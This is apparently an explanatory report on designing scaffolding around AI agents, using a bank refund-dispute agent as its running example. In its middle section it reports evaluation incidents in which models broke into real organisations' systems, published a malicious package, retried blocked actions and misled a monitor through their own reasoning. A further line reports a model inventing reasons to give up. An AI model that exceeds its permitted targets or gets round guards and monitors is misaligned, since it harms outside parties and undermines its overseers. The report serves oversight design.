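A narrow view doesn't necessarily make an agent worse. STAGE's models did better with only the current step's rules than with the full policy. The narrow view hides distractions as well as useful facts, and it becomes harmful when the outcome depends on information the structure has no place for. For example, a customer might mention during the identity check that the hotel has promised to repay her. If that step passes on only her name and passcode, the model that later decides on the refund will never see the remark.

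A model's knowledge of its tools also comes largely from text that developers wrote. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) cites experiments in which agents chose a tool more often after researchers made its description longer or more positive. A developer who praises one search tool and describes another in four words can therefore change which records the agent looks at without writing anything false.

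### Refusals with and without reasons

The wording of a refusal from the scaffolding can affect what the model does next. *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) tested this with search tools, which normally return the closest passages they can find even when none contains the answer. The researchers ran 557 questions with and without the relevant passages in a large collection of Wikipedia text. When the passages were missing, the tool either returned the closest matches as usual or reported the problem in one of several ways. The tool's description did not mention refusals.

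The table shows how often Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly declined to answer when the passages were missing. The second set of questions requires the agent to combine facts from more than one article.

| What the tool returned | First question set | Second question set |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant passages, as usual | 15.6% | 40.7% |
| The same passages with a warning of low confidence | 17.5% | 41.3% |
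| A bare code meaning "no result" | 25.3% | 74.0% |
| The code and an explanation | 34.2% | 80.3% |
| The explanation and advice to search again or answer "unknown" | 69.6% | 91.7% |

Two small Qwen models responded even more strongly to the explanation. Averaged over Haiku and both Qwen models, wrong answers to these questions fell from 64.5% to 10.5%. The soft warning hardly helped, probably because the models could still copy from the passages.

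Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 largely ignored the refusals. With the explanation, they declined to answer only 3.2% of the time, compared with 1.4% with the ordinary tool. They answered from memory instead, and 39% of their answers were correct. A system prompt instruction to answer "unknown" without evidence worked better, and they declined 17.3% of the time. Answering from memory is often sensible for a trivia question, but it would be a serious fault in a dispute agent, because the model has no memory of a customer's card payments and would have to invent them.

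These refusals meant that the tool had found nothing, whereas a guard's refusal means that the agent may not do something. Less evidence exists on how the wording of a guard's refusal affects an agent. In one of Yi and Song's tests, where the scaffolding blocked high-risk steps, the model proposed another step of the same kind within three steps after 42 of 60 blocks. They did not compare explanations, so the test doesn't show whether a clearer reason would have reduced the repetition. Kang and colleagues' work on airline requests suggests that naming the missing step helps, but their guards also differed in other ways.

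### False statements about the surroundings

Unlike a missing fact, a false statement in the prompt can lead a model to misread the facts it does receive. In 2026 Anthropic found four incidents of this kind in tests of its models' hacking skills. Each model had to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a fictional company's computer, in an exercise built by an outside firm. The models were told in the prompt that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open, and they broke into real organisations' systems. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside machines installed. Claude Opus 4.7 took data from a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional one.

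Other faults in the setup contributed. In one exercise, the software automatically shut down the target machine after 24 hours, and the model then searched for it on the internet. In another, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut itself off from its target and tried to end the task, but the command to do so did not work. The model tried to end the task seven more times during the run.

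Anthropic at first mainly blamed the evaluation setup. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. It said the models had arguably reasonable grounds to treat the real systems as simulated, and that a prompt with a clear list of permitted targets would probably have prevented the incidents.

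In September 2026 Anthropic revised this view in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, concluding that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing and had been reckless about possible harm. The investigators showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool results from its run one at a time, without the earlier conversation. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion from only 1% of its actions. For an internal research model, the figures were 66% and 31% over the period when it was testing whether the internet was real.

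This complicates the comparison with Bainbridge's operators, who understood the plant because they had been running it. Mythos 5 had done every step itself, yet copies with no knowledge of the run interpreted the evidence better. A long record of its own actions can evidently mislead a model as well as inform it. Compaction also changed the model's answers when investigators paused the run and asked whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers admitting that they might fell to almost zero after the first compaction and rose to about 40% after the second.

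The investigators also replayed parts of the runs with different information in the context window.

| Model | Information added | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | None | It acted on the real company's system in 69% of replays |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was real and years old | It did so in 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the system forbidding access | It did so in 23%, nearly always only to read |
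| Opus 4.7 | A message from the operator forbidding access | It never did so |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the permitted targets, as the latest message | It stopped in 90% |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, three turns earlier | It stopped in 40% |
| Mythos 5 | No reminder | It never stopped |

Facts about the surroundings changed behaviour less than statements about permission. Opus 4.7 had already recognised that the company was real, but it assumed the company was part of the exercise. At one decision point, stronger evidence of a real connection raised the share of replays in which Mythos 5 mentioned that possibility from about 11% to 88%, but had no clear effect on what it did. Telling Mythos 5 explicitly that the machine was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by that route, but it still looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

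The replays in these experiments began partway through runs in which the models had often already done something harmful, and other models graded most of the results. Despite these limits, the experiments show that correct information is sometimes not enough. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident that supports this, a UK AI Security Institute test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions although the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

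Training also makes a large difference. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

An ordinary business could make the same mistake as the test's designers. Developers at the bank might tell the dispute agent that it is working with test accounts, then accidentally connect its refund tool to the live payment system. Even a careful model with no reason to doubt the prompt might then issue refunds freely to see how the tool behaves, so the payment guard should not rely on the model to report whether the system is live.

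### Keeping the model informed

The cheapest remedy is for code to report what it has done. For the dispute agent, the reports might look like this.

| Event | What the scaffolding reports |
|---|---|
| Code fetches records | Which sources and dates it searched, and which searches failed |
| Code repairs or repeats a call | What went wrong and what it changed |
| A guard refuses a payment | The rule and the permitted way forward |
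| Code shortens the transcript | That a summary has replaced earlier turns, and how to read the originals |
| Code moves the case to a new step | The facts so far, including remarks that fit no field |

The case for telling the model about every intervention rests mostly on logic and analogy. A model can't account for an event that doesn't appear in its context, and hidden corrections have caused trouble for human operators. But Yi and Song showed only that such reports change a model's forecasts, and STAGE's results suggest that extra text can do harm. A sensible compromise is to record every event in the permanent log and show the model only those that could affect its next decision. A successful retry of a harmless search usually wouldn't affect it, but four retries in a row might.

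There is somewhat better evidence for telling the agent why an action was refused, though the effect varies between models. In Claude Code's automatic mode, the model that checks actions gives the agent the reason for each block. In a limited number of replays, Anthropic found that Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company after a block, while Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again. A persistent model can also use the reason to work out how to get round the rule, so the guard should still enforce its blocks. The placement of the instruction may also be worth testing, because in the search experiment Haiku responded best to advice in the tool's result, while the two newer Claude models responded best to advice in the system prompt.

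Code can also give the model a snapshot of the facts established so far, as STAGE does at each step. The experiment with reminders suggests putting the snapshot at the end of the context on every call, because a reminder lost more than half its effect within three turns. That experiment tested a rule about scope in a hacking exercise, so it is only indirect evidence for a list of facts in a card dispute.

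A snapshot is also only as reliable as its source. "No internet access" was an unchecked assumption, and repeating it at every call would have made matters worse. Where possible, code should test such a fact and report the result and when the test ran. The bank's code could query the payment service to find out whether the service is in test mode, instead of copying the answer from a settings file. If code can't check something, the snapshot should list it as unknown.

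A second model can provide another view of the situation if it doesn't simply adopt the first model's. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, because it accepted the repeated claims there that everything was simulated. When the investigators showed it only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. A refund reviewer might likewise do better if it reads the payment records before the acting model's explanation.

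Finally, the model needs a way to object when its instructions don't match what it finds. The best evidence comes from the research model whose target had disappeared. Investigators replayed its run with a new instruction that let it end the task without penalty if the environment had failed and it could justify stopping. It then gave up in every replay within four turns of discovering the shutdown. When the replays started later, with the model already debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40% of them. The option to stop therefore seems to work better if the model has it before it starts looking for alternatives.

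For the dispute agent, the exit could be a tool that sends the case to an employee with a short explanation, such as "the prompt describes these as test accounts, but the payment service reports live ones". The model will sometimes use this tool with a bad excuse. Of the episodes of biased reasoning that Anthropic examined in Mythos 5's training, 18.6% involved an invented reason to give up. The bank can require the model to cite the record or error that prevents it from continuing, and have code check that the record exists. The bank should also test the tool under the conditions where the model would need it, including when the rest of the agent's software has failed.

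## What fixed structure costs in adaptability

If the dispute agent can hand a case to an employee, it doesn't have to follow instructions that don't match what it finds. Each handover takes bank staff time, though, and many will involve cases the workflow's designers never considered. Fixed structure can also limit the agent more over time, because developers add much of it to make up for things the current model does badly, and it tends to stay in place after a better model arrives.

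### Cases the designer did not foresee

*SemaClaw* (2026) points out that a workflow graph can express only the task structures that somebody anticipated. Suppose a customer disputes the bill for a group booking, with charges on three cards and a partial refund already sent to one of them. The number of claims the agent must judge depends on records it hasn't read yet. The designers can either add branches for every such combination in advance or have the graph treat each charge as a separate dispute. If the disputes are separate, the agent might never count the refund on one card against the charges on the others.

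A wrong branch does more damage than a missing one because nothing stops the case. If the bank's policy accepts late claims from customers who were in hospital but the graph omits this exception, the code will refuse every such claim. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this risk for STAGE, whose frozen graphs would enforce any mistake that got past review. A model working from the full policy would probably apply the exception in some cases and miss it in others. That is unfair, but staff may notice inconsistent decisions sooner than a consistent mistake. Testing may also miss the graph's mistake if the people who wrote the test cases misread the policy in the same way.

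Software can find some defects before customers encounter them. *Agentproof* (2026) analysed 18 workflow graphs without running them. In an email workflow, one route ended at a drafted reply with no way forward. A brainstorming workflow passed the discussion from agent to agent in a circle and could never reach its exit. The analysis also found a route, missed by random test runs, on which an agent could draft an email without the required human review.

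Other defects appear only when developers connect two workflows. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a parent workflow that never passes a request to the smaller workflow inside it, although each looks correct on its own. In another example, one step decides whether a user is trying to get round the safety rules, but no later step accepts its decision. Checks for such defects take little effort and are worth running on every version of a graph. They can't find the missing hospital exception, because a graph without it is still well formed.

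### Letting a model revise a running workflow

One remedy is to let a model change the procedure when it goes wrong during a run. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ControlScope*, measured how much this helps. In their main test, a model wrote a Python program for each of 20 file-handling tasks, such as compiling a contact list from student records. The software paused the program at points during the run and showed a reviewer the program, the results so far and the next tool call. The reviewer was the same model, either in a fast mode or in a slower mode that reasons at length. It had one of three levels of permission:

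- It could only let the program continue.
- It could also change the data in the next tool call, such as a file path.
- It could also replace the rest of the program.

Each level includes the options of the levels before it, and the reviewer can always let the program continue. If the reviewer does worse with more permission, the cause must therefore be how it used its options. The researchers generated two programs for each of the 20 tasks, and the table shows how many tasks succeeded.

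| Program | Reviewer | Continue only | Change next call | Replace the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fast, first run | 13 | 13 | 12 |
| 1 | Fast, second run | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| 1 | Reasoning | 13 | 13 | 15 |
| 2 | Fast, required to answer with a tool call | 13 | 13 | 10 |
| 2 | Fast, same settings as the reasoning reviewer | 13 | 11 | 13 |
| 2 | Reasoning, first run | 13 | 14 | 16 |
| 2 | Reasoning, second run | 13 | 14 | 15 |

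With full permission, the reasoning reviewer gained two or three tasks in every run, while the fast reviewer gained nothing overall and lost three tasks in one configuration. These numbers are small and come from related tasks. For one of the three reasoning runs, the 95% interval for the gain is −10 to +28 percentage points.

The successful repairs fixed faults that became visible only during the run. One program read student records one at a time and would have used up its limit of 100 tool calls. The reviewer replaced the loop with a command that reads many files at once, and the task succeeded after 94 calls. Another program misread addresses that contained commas, so the reviewer rewrote the part that split each line into fields. In both cases, changing only the next call's data would have fixed the fault clumsily or not at all.

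The reviewer could also spoil its own repairs. In two failed runs of a task that sorts files into folders by date, it replaced the program 71 and 62 times. When the researchers replayed each replacement without further interference, 49 of the 71 and 46 of the 62 reached the goal, so the reviewer had repeatedly discarded working programs. Simple limits on revision did not help. Keeping only the first replacement lost three successes across 23 runs and gained none. Protecting each replacement for five calls cut the model's output by 19% but lost one task of 20.

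A short calculation, which is not from the paper, shows when revision pays. Let *s* be the share of tasks that the fixed program already completes, *f* the share of its failures that revision repairs, and *b* the share of its successes that revision breaks. The change in the success rate is

*f* × (1 − *s*) − *b* × *s*

In the best reasoning run, revision repaired four of seven failures (*f* = 57%) and broke one of 13 successes (*b* ≈ 8%). At those rates, revision would stop raising the completion rate once the fixed program completed about 88% of tasks by itself. The fast reviewer that broke three tasks repaired none, so it would have done harm however many tasks the fixed program completed by itself.

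Results on other tasks are consistent with this. The fixed program, helped by ordinary recovery after failures, completed all 134 simulated household tasks, and full permission to revise reduced that to 127. On 585 tasks with simulated phone apps, full permission gained 22 tasks and lost 20, even though it came with extra tool calls. On a second set of 87 household tasks, the reasoning reviewer raised successes from 85 to 87, but the runs produced about 30 times as much model output.

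Letting the model change a fixed procedure is worthwhile when the procedure often fails, the failure can be detected during the run, and the model is good enough to fix it. If a bank's reviewed dispute procedure handles 95% of cases correctly, letting the model revise it would help little unless the bank can identify the other 5% and allow revision only in those cases. A missing record type or a third card might identify them.

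The experiment is also only a partial guide to such a procedure. Its fixed programs were a model's unreviewed first attempts, and it used an automatic check to measure success. A revised dispute route might skip a warning the law requires and still reach the right refund. But Ning and colleagues left the system's permissions unchanged while the reviewer rewrote programs, and a bank could do the same. The model could then propose a new order of steps for an unusual case, with the identity check and the payment guard still in force.

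### Structure built for an earlier model

The clearest example of structure that outlived its purpose comes from Anthropic, whose engineers were building software that writes complete applications over several hours. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up too early near its context limit, which the engineers called "context anxiety". Compaction didn't fix this, because the same agent carried on with a shortened history. The engineers then added *context resets*, in which the scaffolding cleared the entire window and started a fresh agent with a structured note about the state of the work and the next steps.

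The resets worked, but they made the software more complicated, used extra tokens and slowed every run. They also made success depend on whether the note contained enough for the next agent. Claude Opus 4.5, which came later, largely lacked the behaviour, so the engineers removed the resets and ran each build as one continuous session with ordinary compaction. Anthropic calls the old resets "dead weight" in *Scaling Managed Agents*.

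The next model, Opus 4.6, made another part unnecessary. The software had divided each build into sprints, in which the agent worked on one feature at a time. The engineers removed the sprints, and the model worked coherently for more than two hours without them. They kept a planner because without one the model started building immediately and produced a less complete application.

They also kept a separate evaluator that clicked through the program, but ran it only at the end. In a music program, it found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button captured no sound. But the evaluator had become an unnecessary expense for tasks the newer model could already do reliably. Even with the same model, then, whether a component is needed can depend on how hard the task is.

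*AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measures how the value of scaffolding changes with the model inside it. In 72 runs, a *builder* model wrote scaffolding for a *target* model that had to answer questions about what characters in a story know, want or believe. The builder could use prompts, checks or code that answered some questions without the target. It could test the scaffolding on 5% of the 3,900 questions, and the researchers then scored it on all of them.

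Five builders wrote scaffolding for both GPT-5.4-mini and the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash. On average, it raised GPT-5.4-mini's score from 48.8% to 75.0%, a gain of 26 points, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 76.1% to 87.1%, a gain of 11. The difference between these gains is larger within individual tests.

| Test | GPT-5.4-mini alone | With scaffolding | Gemini 3.5 Flash alone | With scaffolding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
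| BigToM (did a character notice a change?) | 50% | 89% | 49% | 92% |
| Hi-ToM (beliefs about beliefs) | 57% | 73% | 82% | 77% |
| MMToM-QA (goals inferred from actions) | 41% | 70% | 75% | 84% |
| MuMA-ToM (several people's goals and beliefs) | 47% | 71% | 98% | 96% |

Nearly all of Gemini's gain came from BigToM, where it had started no better than the weaker model and where code could exploit regular patterns in the questions. On the two tests where Gemini already did well, scaffolding lowered its scores on average. Its score fell in 9 of the 20 combinations of builder and test, including at least one for every builder, while GPT-5.4-mini's score fell in none.

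Even the best scaffolding makes some right answers wrong. It corrected 1,717 wrong answers and spoiled 105 right ones for GPT-5.4-mini, and corrected 772 and spoiled 63 for Gemini. The earlier formula also applies to changes made by the scaffolding. As the model improves, *s* rises, which leaves fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil.

Qian and colleagues report a correlation of 0.75 between the gain on a test and the room for improvement. Some of that correlation is arithmetic, since a model that starts at 98% can't gain more than two points. The falls in Gemini's scores are better evidence of real harm from fixed structure. But the study compares only two targets, from different companies, on questions that need no tools or actions.

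Studies of working agents mostly agree that the benefit of fixed scaffolding shrinks as models get stronger. *Beyond the Model* (2026) found that on a standard software-repair benchmark, OpenCode, a full-featured coding agent, beat a minimal one by about 6 points with Qwen3-Max and by 2.7 points with the newer Qwen3.7-Max. Very weak models also gained less, perhaps because they couldn't use the extra features reliably. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) reports that a hand-designed search procedure for machine-learning projects helped weaker models, while stronger ones did as well or better in a plain session.

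Weaker models don't always gain more from scaffolding. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) cites a comparison of ten models in which richer scaffolding helped stronger models more on open-ended work in a codebase. On the research tasks in *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a weaker model scored between 56% and 58% with every scaffold, while the choice of scaffold affected Claude Opus 4.7's score much more. A minimal agent outperformed feature-rich ones. Weak models may sometimes gain little from scaffolding because the task is too hard for them.

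### Why a better model may still need scaffolding

In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) give a mathematical reason to doubt that scaffolding will eventually become unnecessary, despite what these results might suggest. They prove, under a widely believed assumption, that a model that can perform every step of a computation may be unable to represent the whole computation.

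Their example is finding a route through a network of one-way links. Suppose the bank wants to know whether money could have moved from account *s* to account *t* through any chain of transfers among *N* accounts. A model can easily look up whether one account sent money directly to another. Scaffolding can turn these lookups into an answer:

1. It starts a list of reachable accounts containing only *s*.
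2. It takes an account from the list and asks the model about each possible transfer out of it.
3. It adds any new accounts to the list and remembers which accounts it has already examined.
4. It stops when it reaches *t* or runs out of accounts.

This takes at most *N*² questions to the model and an amount of memory proportional to *N*. The theorem concerns a model that must instead answer from the whole network at once. It rests on these conditions:

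- The number of layers in the model stays fixed as the network grows, its size grows no faster than a polynomial in the input length, and its arithmetic has limited precision.
- The model may write out some reasoning first, but only about log *n* tokens for an input of length *n*.
- NL is not contained in TC⁰. NL is the class of problems that a nondeterministic computer can solve with memory proportional to log *n*. TC⁰ is the class that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve using gates that count their inputs.

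Under these conditions, no such model answers correctly for every network. Earlier work showed that TC⁰ circuits can simulate a fixed-depth model of this kind. Short reasoning doesn't help, because there are only polynomially many possible texts of that length, and a circuit can check them all in parallel. If the model could always find the route, route-finding would be in TC⁰. Every problem in NL can be converted into a route-finding problem, so all of NL would also be in TC⁰, which contradicts the assumption.

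Gai and colleagues found a similar gap in practice. They trained small models on transcripts of scaffolded runs, hoping the models would learn to do without the scaffolding. On box-pushing puzzles and nested brackets, the trained models never matched a scaffolded model of the same size. On competition mathematics, a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 43.6% with scaffolding that called it 85 times, and about 36% after training to reproduce such runs in a single response.

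The gap closed when the researchers relaxed the conditions. Larger models matched and then beat the scaffolded small ones on the puzzles, and a 4-billion-parameter model did so in mathematics. On an arithmetic task, a model trained to write out at least 19 of the 20 steps did as well as the scaffolded version. The result therefore shows a limit on what training can add to a model of fixed size that answers briefly, but it shows no such limit for larger models that reason at length, as most current agents do.

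The theorem is also a weaker argument for fixed control than it first appears. Its scaffolding supplies repeated calls and a memory, and a free-running agent loop has both. A capable agent could write its own program to search the transfers. The theorem also concerns networks that grow without limit, while a card dispute has perhaps 26 steps. It gives the bank a reason to keep a loop, storage and code execution around any model, but not to keep a particular order of steps.

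### Limits on ability and limits on authority

Developers fix some duties in code because the model performs them badly, and others because they want to limit what the model may do. One way to tell these apart is to ask whether the bank would still want code to decide if a model performed the duty perfectly in every test the bank could run.

| Fixed part | Why code has it | With a model that passes every test |
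|---|---|---|
| Context resets | The model stops too early | The bank can remove them |
| Only the current step's rules in view | Cheaper models miss conditions in the full policy | The bank can show the full policy |
| Approval of refunds above $500 | The agent may not spend more by itself | The bank may raise the limit but still needs one |
| Payment credentials out of reach | Whoever controlled the agent could otherwise pay themselves | They stay out of reach |

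*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes Danus, a group of theorem-proving agents whose fixed structure both compensated for the model's weakness and separated roles. A main agent assigned small problems to workers, and a verifier decided which results to accept. The software enforced these roles by limiting which tools each agent could call, so the main agent could not add a result to the shared record. When GPT-6 Astra came out, the developers replaced Danus with a redesigned system, Pharos, because stronger workers could handle harder problems than Danus gave them. Liu expects parts that compensate for a weakness to become unnecessary, but sees no obvious reason why separate roles should depend on a model's strength.

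A separate checker can become unnecessary as the model improves, or it can remain useful. Anthropic's evaluator compensated for a model that overrated its own work, so Anthropic could remove it once the work became reliable. In Danus, the verifier's authority to reject results matters even if the workers are usually right, because one false result can undermine everything built on it.

A more capable model is a good reason to raise a limit on the agent's authority if the bank set that limit by comparing the cost of review with the expected loss from errors. Suppose the bank set the $500 limit this way. An employee's review costs $8 and always catches a wrong refund, and a wrong refund costs the bank the full amount. Review is then worth its cost when the chance of error times the refund amount exceeds $8. If the agent gets 1.6% of refunds wrong, the break-even amount is $500. If a better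 model halves the error rate, the break-even amount rises to $1,000.

But the 1.6% figure describes ordinary customers. A thief with a trick that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred tries, and will ask for the largest refund available. The limit also caps that loss, and an average error rate can't be used to decide how high the limit should be.

Greater capability can make a model more dangerous, which is why Anthropic's engineers put access tokens out of their agent's reach instead of just limiting them. Claude Mythos 5 had ample ability in the hacking tests and used it recklessly. A model's authority should depend partly on how it behaves under pressure or attack, which a higher score on refund cases doesn't measure.

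The strongest objection to limiting an agent's authority is that the limits can also harm people. Customers wait for approval of legitimate refunds, and a fixed guard can block permitted work, as ToolGuard did on airline requests. If the model eventually judges large refunds better than employees do, requiring their approval may add errors. The bank could then replace approval of every payment with random audits, a daily spending cap and an employee who can stop the agent. This would give the model more discretion while still letting the bank limit its losses. However good the model is, the people who will answer for those losses should decide whether to make the change.

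Some fixed parts fit neither group. The permanent log and the identifiers that prevent double payments guard against crashes and lost messages, which happen with any model. Dai (2026), in *The Empire, Long Divided, Must Unite*, found this division in the source code and development history of three agent systems. DeepAgents began with many built-in features, then removed its planning tool from the default setup and kept it as an option for one model. Pi began as a minimal system and added durable records and a way to resume after a crash. Dai summarizes the pattern as "thinner in coaching, thicker in durability". Three programming agents, one of which reuses code from another, are too few to establish a law, but the pattern makes sense.

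### Interfaces that let a duty move

A bank can't know which duties the next model will perform well, so it should make them easy to reassign. Anthropic's engineers patterned the company's hosted agent service on operating systems. A program reads a file the same way whether it is on a 1970s disk or a modern drive, so manufacturers can change the drive without breaking the program. The service similarly separates the session log, the loop that calls the model, and the environment where programs run. The loop calls every environment the same way, by sending a tool's name and input and receiving text.

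The first version put everything in one container, partly because earlier models couldn't manage several environments at once. Later models could, and the container became the limitation. It also caused trouble when customers wanted the agent to work inside their own networks, because the software was written on the assumption that everything the agent needed was in the same place. Separating the parts removed that assumption and cut the typical wait for the first token of a response by about 60%, because the model could begin without waiting for a container to start.

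For the dispute agent, the bank could define judging a claim as an operation that takes the case record and returns a decision, the rule applied and the supporting evidence. A formula, a model or an employee could perform it. The payment guard would check the result the same way regardless, so the bank could change who or what judges claims without rewriting the guard. The interface is itself a fixed structure, so it should include ways to handle unanticipated cases, such as a field for facts that fit nowhere else and a result meaning "this procedure does not apply".

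Small, separate components also make changes easier to undo. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) stores seven kinds of component, including tools, memory and prompts, in separate files and records each edit separately. Its automatic process begins with a single command-line tool, and every addition must be justified by test results. Barbaste and colleagues report that, on their own measure, the finished memory component added 5.6 points to that system's score, tools 3.3 and intermediate checks 2.2, while the new system prompt lowered it by 2.3. Without separate tests, the developers would probably have kept the harmful prompt along with the useful parts.

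### Removal tests

In *Agent Harness Design*, Anthropic recommends asking "what can I stop doing?" whenever models improve. Developers can answer this with a removal test, which runs the agent with and without one component. When Anthropic's engineers first cut back their application-building software radically, its performance fell and they couldn't tell which missing component was responsible. After that, they removed one component at a time.

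For the dispute agent, a test might go as follows:

1. The developers record why each fixed part exists, including whether it compensates for a weakness or limits authority.
2. When a new model arrives, they run the complete agent and a version without one part on the same past cases, several times each.
3. They count the cases the part rescues and the cases it spoils, along with rule violations, cost and delay.
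4. They repeat the comparison on cases nobody used while developing the agent.
5. If the part no longer helps, they switch it off for a small share of live cases and keep it ready to switch back on.

The fourth step matters because a useful part can look useless on familiar cases. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) tested scaffolding that had evolved around a 4-billion-parameter model. Removing a gate that checked the work before the agent finished did not lower the score on the development tasks. On new tasks, the score fell by 7.7 points, and the share of runs that delivered a result dropped from 88% to 73%.

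Testing one part at a time can also mislead. In the same study, a 9-billion-parameter model's score with only a record of progress was within noise of its score with no scaffolding. When the agent also had a file of lessons from earlier tasks, the score on new tasks rose by 9.2 points. A developer who tested only the record would have discarded it and missed this gain, so parts that share information need to be tested together.

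A bank also should not assume that removing scaffolding will succeed. *Harness^2* (2026) tested evolved scaffolding with Gemini 3.5 Flash and found that every group of components still contributed. The complete version averaged 80.8. Removing the prompts lowered the average to 79.3, removing the scripts lowered it to 77.1, and removing the skills lowered it to 75.5.

The results may not carry over to another model, even a close relative. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on banking conduct rules under five kinds of scaffolding, with 156 cases for each combination. One Qwen model was correct in 93.6% of cases with a reviewer and 82.1% when it had to search for the policy. The scaffolding made a significant difference for DeepSeek V4 Flash and no detectable difference for V4.1 Flash. The evidence that the effect varies between models is only suggestive (p = 0.07), but repeating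 the test for each new model costs little compared with a compliance failure. *DarwinX* (2026) notes that its experiments didn't measure how much scaffolding remains useful after a change of model.

Limits on authority need a different test. Barbaste and colleagues point out that businesses need safety measures whose value benchmarks don't capture. Removing the payment guard might therefore leave task scores unchanged or even improve them. Rare failures also take many runs to rule out. If the agent makes no forbidden payment in 300 independent runs, the true rate could still be about 1%. Ruling out a rate of one in a thousand with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 runs without a forbidden payment.

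The bank can leave the guard on and count how often the new model proposes a payment that the guard refuses, both in ordinary cases and in staged attacks. A high count is a clear reason to keep the guard, but a low count is harder to interpret, because a model that has read about the limit in its instructions may avoid proposing payments it would otherwise have made.

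## What fixed duties give the people who oversee the agent

The bank can count the payments its guard refuses because the guard is code that runs on every payment and can record each result. Overseers can also inspect, test and replay such code. For example, if a rule says that refunds above $500 need an employee's approval, an auditor can read the rule before the agent handles any cases. She can test it with refunds of $499, $500 and $501, and expect the same results in live use. Each time the rule runs, the scaffolding can log the amount, the version of the rule and the outcome. If a $700 refund goes out without approval, a developer can run the logged inputs again and find the faulty line. Anthropic lists this kind of replay as an advantage of dedicated tools.

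An auditor can read a rule that is only in the prompt, but she can't tell from it what the model will do. A failed case may also succeed when a developer reruns it, which makes the cause hard to find.

Canale (2026), in *The Last Human Gate*, measured the difference on reviews that companies carry out before they buy or build software, such as security and legal reviews. The test used 300 invented projects, each with several reviews. Ordinary code that applied the written rules got all 1,700 reviews right. Three models with the same rules and facts got 95%, 83% and 74% of reviews right, and got every review right for only 77%, 42% and 25% of projects. The comparison favours code because Canale supplied the facts in structured form, whereas in a real dispute somebody first has to extract them from a customer's message.

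### Passed checks and sound judgements

As with completion checks, a log of passed steps doesn't show that the hotel owed the customer anything. Canale notes that a required format has the same limit, because it can reject a malformed record but can't prove that the decision in a record is correct.

Overseers can easily forget this. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers completed tasks with a coding agent whose code sometimes contained a silent defect, one that passed the automatic checks. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functionality, but the programmers resolved only 28 of 71 silent defects. In 79% of the tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 on the others, though some of the extra time probably went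 into the repair. Nobody worked without checks, so the study can't show whether seeing code pass them made people less careful.

### Five levels of autonomy

The essay *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, sorts agents by what they leave for a person to do.

| Level | The person's role | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, with help from the agent on request |
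| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over any part |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent plans and acts |
| 4 | Approver | Resolves blockages and signs off on consequential actions |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs and can only switch the agent off |

The essay argues that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent consult someone before every action, or let a weak one run alone on a simple task. For example, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) rates Claude Code's autonomy anywhere from level 1 to level 4, depending on the mode the user selects.

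The dispute agent could have either of these designs, with the same model in both:

- Code follows a fixed procedure, applies the formula for double charges and pays. The model only reads the customer's messages and writes replies. Staff can read the logs and switch the agent off. This is level 5.
- The model picks the records, chooses each step and weighs the claim, but it asks an employee for guidance whenever the customer's account conflicts with the hotel's. This is level 3.

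(The essay defines the user as whoever makes the request, which here would be the customer. For oversight, the employee's role matters more.)

The model has far more discretion in the second design, yet the agent has less autonomy. The levels measure how much the agent involves a person, not how the model and the scaffolding divide the remaining work. A Level 5 agent could be a short script that an auditor can read in an afternoon or a model whose behavior nobody can predict, so an overseer needs to know both the level and the division of work.

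*An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues, 2026) treats autonomy as authority that depends on the task, the context and how the parties work together, rather than as one fixed level for each agent. The bank's employee might therefore be an observer while the agent gathers evidence and an approver when the agent makes a payment.

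The Knight Institute essay proposes finding an agent's level with a test in which the agent first works alone, then with increasing human help, until it reaches a set success rate. Reading the agent's code isn't enough, according to the essay, because code doesn't show how the agent and its user interact.

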